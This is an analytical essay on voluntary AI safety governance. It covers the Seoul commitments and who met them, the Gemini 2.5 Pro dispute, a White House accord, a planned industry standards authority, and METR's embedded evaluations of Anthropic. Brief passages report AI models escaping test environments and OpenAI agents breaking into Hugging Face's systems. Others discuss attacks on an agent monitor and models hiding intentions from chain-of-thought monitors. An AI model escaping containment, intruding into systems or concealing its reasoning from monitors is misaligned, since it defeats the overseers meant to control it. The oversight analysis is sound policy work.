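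The Seoul commitments could be called a second-party standard because they are collective. Rival companies accepted the same text, much as members of a trade association accept its code, and each can see whether the others have published their frameworks. The resemblance to such a code is weak, though, because no association wrote or oversees the commitments, and the signatories have no joint organisation that could question a company about a missing framework.

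The fourth category of the 2001 typology, government sponsorship, is a better fit because it correctly describes the commitments' origin. But the commitments do not create an official post for comparing frameworks with paragraphs I to VIII, though the term "government-backed" may suggest one to readers.

The text of the commitments best fits the remaining placement, a shared promise to write first-party codes. At the time, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the companies as basically committing to write responsible scaling policies. The post called this roughly the best commitment available short of everyone adopting one specific policy, but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them.

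The Seoul commitments set a common outline and a deadline, which a code that a company writes unprompted lacks. An outsider can compare a company's framework with the outline and identify what is missing.

The placement of the commitments depends on who writes the rules and who checks compliance, so more signatures would not change it. If the two host governments appointed a body to review each framework against the eight paragraphs and publish its findings, the companies' codes would have third-party checking. If that body also set the thresholds, the companies would no longer write all the rules. If an industry association took over the text and enforced it, the text would become a second-party standard.

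### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories of the Seoul commitments and their frameworks. A version from shortly after the summit shows which signatories had published frameworks by then, and a version from December 2025 shows which had done so since.

| Status | First sixteen signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
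|---|---|---|
| Framework on the list shortly after Paris | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| Published later | None | Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the first sixteen companies had a framework at about the time of the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. That draft may have been late, because the copy linked in a March 2025 edition of METR's comparison (METR (2025)) has 20 February in its file name, though that could be the date of a revision. IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework and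 six had published nothing of the kind.

The deadline probably still had some effect. METR covered three policies in its first comparison, in August 2024, and twelve by March 2025. Several of the new documents have February 2025 in their file names. Some of these companies might have published anyway, but it is unlikely that they would all have done so in the same few weeks.

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and concluded that most of the original signatories had not met every component of the pledge. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), the group's press release of 19 February 2025, names Meta and xAI alongside Mistral among those that fell short, although Meta and xAI had each published something.

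Paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments call for thresholds and for a readiness to halt both development and deployment. METR's tally from December 2025 similarly found all three elements in only six of the twelve frameworks: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those of Naver and xAI, for example, had no conditions for halting development. It is even harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the commitments in them too vague to tell.

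Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to its general safety record. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral and xAI, which had signed, and to DeepSeek, which had not. The index covers much more than adherence to the commitments, so a failing grade does not prove that a signatory breached them.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

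The fullest public argument about compliance concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. Within days Google opened the model to all its free users. On 3 April a Google product head said that the card was missing because the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw a breach of the company's public promises.

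Google published a card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that gave detailed results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, accuses Google of breaching paragraph VIII. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute received the model only after its release.

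PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* accuses Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII and of violating the spirit of paragraph I. PauseAI is right not to press the second charge further. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, which Google says it carried out, and companies need to consider outside results only "as appropriate". The text also gives the British institute no special claim on Google, because it defines a company's home government by its headquarters, and Google's are in the United States.

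Google's compliance with Paragraph VIII is harder to defend. For five months the company did not tell the public whether any government had tested the model, even though Fortune had asked. Its best defence is that the paragraph sets no deadline, so an answer in August still counts. This is a fair reading of the wording, though it only weakly justifies the delay.

The letter's three demands would close these gaps. The parliamentarians want Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say who tested each model and when. There would have been much less dispute if the Seoul text had included these points.

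Meta and OpenAI were criticised too. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and each company makes that comparison for itself.

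### Evidence from the White House pledge of 2023

No one has published a comparable score for every part of the Seoul text, but researchers have scored an earlier pledge. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

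They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the pledge, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and awarded a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had met the indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

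These figures measure what companies have shown in public, not the share of promises they have kept. A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence. The figures can understate compliance, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft and only one of the eight commitments was a promise of public reporting. Some signatories barely develop models, so a promise about model weights hardly applied to them. The figures can also overstate compliance, because a company's own document may describe a practice that its staff do not follow.

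The study gives direct evidence only on the opening of the Seoul text, which repeats the eight White House practices in the same order, from testing by simulated attackers to research on society's great challenges. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories were among the sixteen companies scored. It has little bearing on the numbered paragraphs, because the White House pledge had no equivalent of the thresholds or the promise to halt, and the researchers stopped collecting evidence six weeks before the Paris deadline. It also can't show that either pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues want companies to report on each commitment within a set period, such as six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made any difference.

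Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on the security of model weights at the end of 2024. A year later, METR found provisions on protecting weights in all three companies' frameworks. The White House pledge covered weight security but required no document about it, whereas at Seoul companies promised to publish a framework that covered security controls for unreleased weights. The duty to publish seems to have led companies to make statements about weight security that they had not made under the White House pledge. Neither METR's count nor the study can show whether the weights are any safer.

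### Later summits

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 could have added a monitor, but instead it produced a new pledge on other subjects, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Leading AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam endorsed it. Under the first commitment, companies publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The second covers testing how well AI works across languages and local contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026).

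Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that participants in the New Delhi commitments remain free to choose their tools and testing methods. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that the summit's declaration, which representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed, also consists of voluntary principles. Published accounts of the summit do not mention a body to review the Seoul frameworks.

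South Korea was one of the two original hosts. In June 2026 its AI safety institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on a global framework for evaluating AI security and on assessments suited to the Korean language and society. *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) describes it as the fourth such national partnership, after those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. These partnerships may give governments a closer look at OpenAI's models, but they don't cover the other nineteen signatories.

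The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026) reported that technology executives agreed on voluntary standards at the White House in September 2026. That accord is separate from the Seoul text. In November ten countries, including both Seoul hosts, adopted the San Francisco Declaration. It commits governments to protect AI technology and its supply chains from hostile actors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*.

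## Placing industry bodies and the White House accord

Unlike second-party standards, the Seoul commitments have no industry association behind them. But members can ignore a code that their association publishes. A working code must be written in terms specific enough for someone to recognise a breach, and members must have a duty to follow it. The association must also monitor its members, through compulsory reports or through inspections by its own staff or people from other member companies, and have a penalty for breaches. The usual penalty is expulsion, which deters only companies that would lose something by leaving.

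### The nuclear industry's example

The American nuclear industry built an association that has all of this. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the companies saw their position. An accident at the worst plant could bring harsher rules or even closure for the best one, so each company had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved.

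INPO's code is a set of performance objectives and criteria for running a plant, including its operations, maintenance and training. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what it sees with the criteria. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. INPO then reports to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

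The public doesn't see the ratings, but the other chief executives do, at a closed yearly meeting. Rees attributes much of INPO's influence to this arrangement, because the head of a badly rated plant has to face peers who know the rating and may themselves suffer for it. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

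Embarrassment and insurance were not always enough. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's private criticism then had far more force. The president and chairman of the company that owned the plant left soon after INPO sent it a harsh assessment of its senior management.

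INPO's contribution to the industry's later improvement is hard to determine, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. AI developers would also find INPO hard to copy, because they sell competing products and guard their methods closely. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could show another utility's engineers round a plant without losing customers.

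### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, opens membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a "strong commitment" to their safety, and are willing to take part in joint work. It defines frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this would exclude a company whose best model only matched the most advanced one. The announcement doesn't explain how a company demonstrates strong commitment. A company could meet all these membership conditions without promising to do anything specific with its next model.

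The Forum mainly produces knowledge and funds research. It publishes technical reports and short briefs on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. With philanthropic partners, it set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* also states that the Forum aims to support government and multilateral efforts, such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and to build on the work of existing industry and civil-society groups.

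The Forum most resembles INPO in its sharing agreement, since INPO also circulates reports of mishaps so that plants can learn from each other. But the Forum has no public procedure for inspecting, rating or expelling members, and its reports are only advice. It is an industry association without a second-party standard, so a company's membership shows only that its peers admitted it, not that its practices are safe.

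The Forum's six members were also the six highest scorers on the 2023 White House pledge, but that may only be because the Forum attracts large companies that publish a lot about safety.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, here means AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the signatories.

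The accord fits on one page and describes four layers of control. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for putting the layers in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
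| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company deals with the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord |

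The external auditor is the most important addition, since a company could keep the Seoul commitments without involving any outsider.

The accord leaves out most of what would give outside auditors authority. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, how they should test, or what they must report. Companies don't have to publish the findings, and the government neither selects nor approves the auditors. No federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance, and a company that breaks its word faces no penalty. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the document doesn't set a common testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable.

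Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes a developer that hires the firm that helped design its controls, agrees a narrow scope with it and receives a favourable report (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The developer would have kept its commitment under the accord. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the page.

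The phrase "as intended" raises a further difficulty, because the company designs the controls and so decides what they are intended to do. An auditor who finds that a weak control works as designed would have to report a success. ISO 14001 has much the same problem because it lets organizations choose their own baselines.

The "independent" board committee is still part of the company. Directors who don't work for management can challenge management's decisions, which could matter a great deal if staff want to release a model despite a bad finding. But according to the White House statement, the committee will also review compliance with the accord, which means the company will be checking its own compliance.

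The companies could fill some of the gaps, since they also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If those meetings produced a detailed code that the signatories had to follow, the accord would start to look like a second-party standard. The December dates are slightly awkward because companies are to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards, the obvious criteria for an audit, have to exist. Hiring early does no harm if the auditor waits for the criteria or helps to expose weak ones. It would be worse if the company and its auditor settled the criteria between themselves.

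For now, the accord is a government-sponsored promise by each company to control itself and to have an outsider it chooses check the controls. It has an outline of a code, a moral duty to follow it and a form of inspection, but no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

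The administration has since given the accord a little more weight. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Later that month, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The warning has some force because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers. But neither the October warning nor the December meeting added a penalty to the accord. Because the president created the task force, its interest could also fade if his does.

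### The planned standards authority

The third arrangement exists only as a plan, and the plan has changed since Demis Hassabis proposed it on 14 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a US-led body that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. FINRA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms. Hassabis wanted the body to be a partnership between government and industry, overseen by government and paid for by industry. Scripps News reports that he wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers to staff it.

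His reason for industry funding was that large-scale testing needs people whom AI companies would otherwise hire and a lot of computing power, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Industry funding is a familiar weakness in a body that checks companies, but here the companies would jointly fund one body, so no single developer could threaten to take its business elsewhere. How well this works depends on whether a large contributor can withhold its share.

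That same week, Sam Altman and Amodei published their own plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. Bloomberg reported in July that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was also considering an independent agency modeled on FINRA that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

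On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had initially wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

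The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports three planned functions: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Certifying auditors would address the biggest gap in the White House accord, which lets a company call any firm it likes an independent auditor. Accreditation by a body that the audited companies control is still weaker than accreditation by an independent one.

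All of this comes from anonymous sources. The reports don't state whether the authority would test models itself, as Hassabis proposed, or only write standards for testing, and its enforcement powers are unknown. It might still have an independent board and staff without government oversight, but the reports describe neither, except to say that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

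None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December, although their stated target had not yet passed. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere were among ten companies that joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta did not sign, and it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the promise. Only two of the three companies planning an authority have therefore signed the pledge.

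If the authority opens as reported, it will have an association and a written code. The code will be a second-party standard if members have to follow it and the authority checks whether they do. The standard's strength will depend on the penalty for breaking the code, and the comparison with FINRA is misleading on that point.

### Why FINRA is a special case

FINRA resembles an industry association in that it is a private non-profit corporation, funded by its member firms, that writes and enforces rules for them. It can examine a firm's records and fine, suspend or expel the firm.

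Membership, however, is effectively mandatory, because federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business. A developer that left the AI authority, or never joined, could go on training and selling models as before. It might lose some customers or pay more for insurance, but only if customers and insurers cared whether it was a member.

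FINRA also answers to the SEC, which must approve most of its rule changes, can amend its rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. This oversight protects the public from a regulator that is too friendly to its members, and small members from one that their larger rivals might influence.

| Question | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The authority |
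| Must companies join? | Yes, with few exceptions | No law requires it |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
| What follows from failure? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Not settled |
| Who oversees the body? | The SEC | No government body |

FINRA is therefore a poor example of what an industry can achieve by organising itself. Its rules are hardly voluntary, since companies must follow them to do business. Hassabis's July proposal, which included government oversight, was fairly close to this model. The September version would keep FINRA's name for respectability but drop the arrangements that make companies obey FINRA.

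INPO is the more useful comparison for a private authority, since the nuclear companies founded it themselves. But INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. The nearest equivalent to that regulator in American AI policy is a voluntary system that lets companies submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. Scripps News calls the system opaque because the government has not published which models qualify or how the review works.

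### Objections and replies

The sharpest attack came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. He accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere later signed the Paris call, which is consistent with his position, since the call also commits companies to common standards but had governments and smaller developers behind it from the start.

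The worry is reasonable, because three companies that write the testing rules could, even unintentionally, favour their own products and budgets. A test that costs several million dollars is a minor expense for Google but might bankrupt a start-up. Sacks makes a related complaint about Amodei's proposals for legislation, which he calls "regulatory capture". In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that large companies with one family of models can absorb such fixed costs, while the makers of many small custom models can't.

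Hassabis proposed including open-source developers on the body's staff, which would partly address Gomez's point if the three companies keep that feature. The body could also limit its strictest tests to the most capable models, which few start-ups make. But safety advocates have long pointed out that small models carry risks too, especially models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Giving the body a wider reach would cover those risks better, but it would also give more substance to Sacks's complaint about cost.

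Altman's main reply is that companies need to coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". He adds that people become frightened when they suspect some in the industry won't do the right thing. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for softening its own policy. It is a reason to have common rules, but it leaves open whether three of the competitors should write them.

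Meta's opposition is harder to assess. Politico reported that Zuckerberg advised Trump against a standards body in a phone call during the summer, but the public accounts don't give his reasons. He later signed the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. He may accept auditing but object to having one body judge every company, though this is a guess. An authority that Meta didn't join could not impose a slowdown on one of the largest developers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN in September that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be.

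Competition law raises a separate problem. Rivals in the United States may usually agree on technical standards, but courts are suspicious of agreements to restrict output, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like one. Setting standards can also lead to antitrust liability. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after members of one of its committees, including an employee of a leading maker of boiler safety devices, used a letter about the society's code to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe.

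Government oversight can protect an industry body from competition law. In 1975 the same court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates were immune because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An AI body that rested only on an executive order would not automatically have had this protection, and a wholly private one has an even weaker claim to it. The companies could lower the risk by publishing their criteria, opening membership and letting each developer decide its own release dates, but letting developers set their own dates would mean giving up the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis had in mind.

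Other critics think the plan is too lenient on the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", and Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The companies' leaders have largely stopped disputing this. Amodei now argues that universal compliance requires a law, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sees "no path forward without regulation". For them, a private authority is worth having in the meantime, and it could develop tests that a regulator might later adopt. The danger is that politicians will treat it as a reason not to legislate, much as Sacks treated the accord as evidence that companies had already accepted responsibility.

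## Placing outside evaluators and auditors

The planned authority would certify outside auditors, but auditing is only one of at least four services that people call "independent assessment." A good result in one is weak evidence of a good result in another.

| Service | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, or what does it tend to do? | Whether the company acts on the result |
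| Reviewing a risk report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusions? | Whether the company keeps its other promises |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company do what its framework requires? | Whether the framework requires enough |
| Certifying against an outside standard | Does the company or model meet requirements that someone else wrote? | Anything the standard doesn't cover |

METR tests AI models, including some before release, and also tests safeguards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

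METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The nearest real example of compliance auditing is the yearly procedural check in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Organisations can also be certified against an AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it concerns how an organisation manages its AI work.

### What METR saw in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. It concludes that the risk from the models then in use was very low but not negligible. Anthropic asked METR to check the report's argument.

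METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the evidence Anthropic shared in unusual detail. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability, and that METR knew of every unusual feature that might make the model more capable than it looked.

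To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

The most useful exchange concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour will then miss them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

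METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have almost instinctive misaligned tendencies that did not appear in its written reasoning and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal. The final review lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version. METR judged none of them serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

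METR also assessed the redactions in the public version and found them reasonable on balance. It could do this because it had read the unredacted version, which the public cannot see.

The review had considerable limits. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into its newer models. Almost all the non-public evidence came from Anthropic, so a company intent on deceiving its reviewer could probably have done so. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to submit its text to Anthropic before publication, although Anthropic made no changes. METR assessed an argument about risk and did not check whether Anthropic had followed each clause of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so nobody could cite the review as an audit of compliance.

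### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits.

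Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for other developers. According to the article, it will still generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from their colleagues, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

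Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Until then, Anthropic could call both SecureBio and METR independent evaluators, even though it can stop SecureBio, but not METR, from publishing.

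The five questions give this profile for METR's embedded team:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Anthropic writes its safety framework; METR chooses its own methods and criteria for judging risk |
| Who checks? | Six METR employees |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Who sees the findings? | The public, apart from redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand |
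| What follows from failure? | METR can publish; the announced terms set no further penalty |

The arrangement is much stronger on checking and publication than anything in the 2025 pilot, but the consequences of failure have hardly changed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The difference is large because bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation and can only report what it finds.

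Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how a company's power to redact can limit an evaluator's right to publish. They came from an assessment that began before the embedding and under separate terms, so they don't test the new arrangement directly. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders would have especially wanted to examine it themselves.

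According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect the company's lead, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell how much of the redaction each reason accounts for.

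In the companion review, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but expressed doubt about the threshold for automated AI research. Companies seldom publish such doubts about themselves, but METR could do so as an outside reviewer.

METR's name on a document doesn't show the terms under which it was produced, so readers need to check them for each document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the result. The review came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced access without a veto. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review of the text.

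### Money and dependence

METR depends on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also give it free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use.

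Under this arrangement, METR does not depend on the client's fee, as auditors usually do, but it still needs the client's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges how this affects its judgement. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. METR is independent in ISO's terms, since no developer controls it, but its wish to be invited back puts some pressure on its impartiality.

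Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture has the more familiar weakness that the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

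Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate clients. Anthropic's own conditions say that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well meet that condition as written. It still matters whether the people who evaluate Claude report to the people who sell it. Anthropic would prefer an arrangement in which no single company pays its own evaluator, and this would remove much of the doubt.

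### What other companies have done

OpenAI has given outsiders a good deal of access, mostly for specific tasks. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records.

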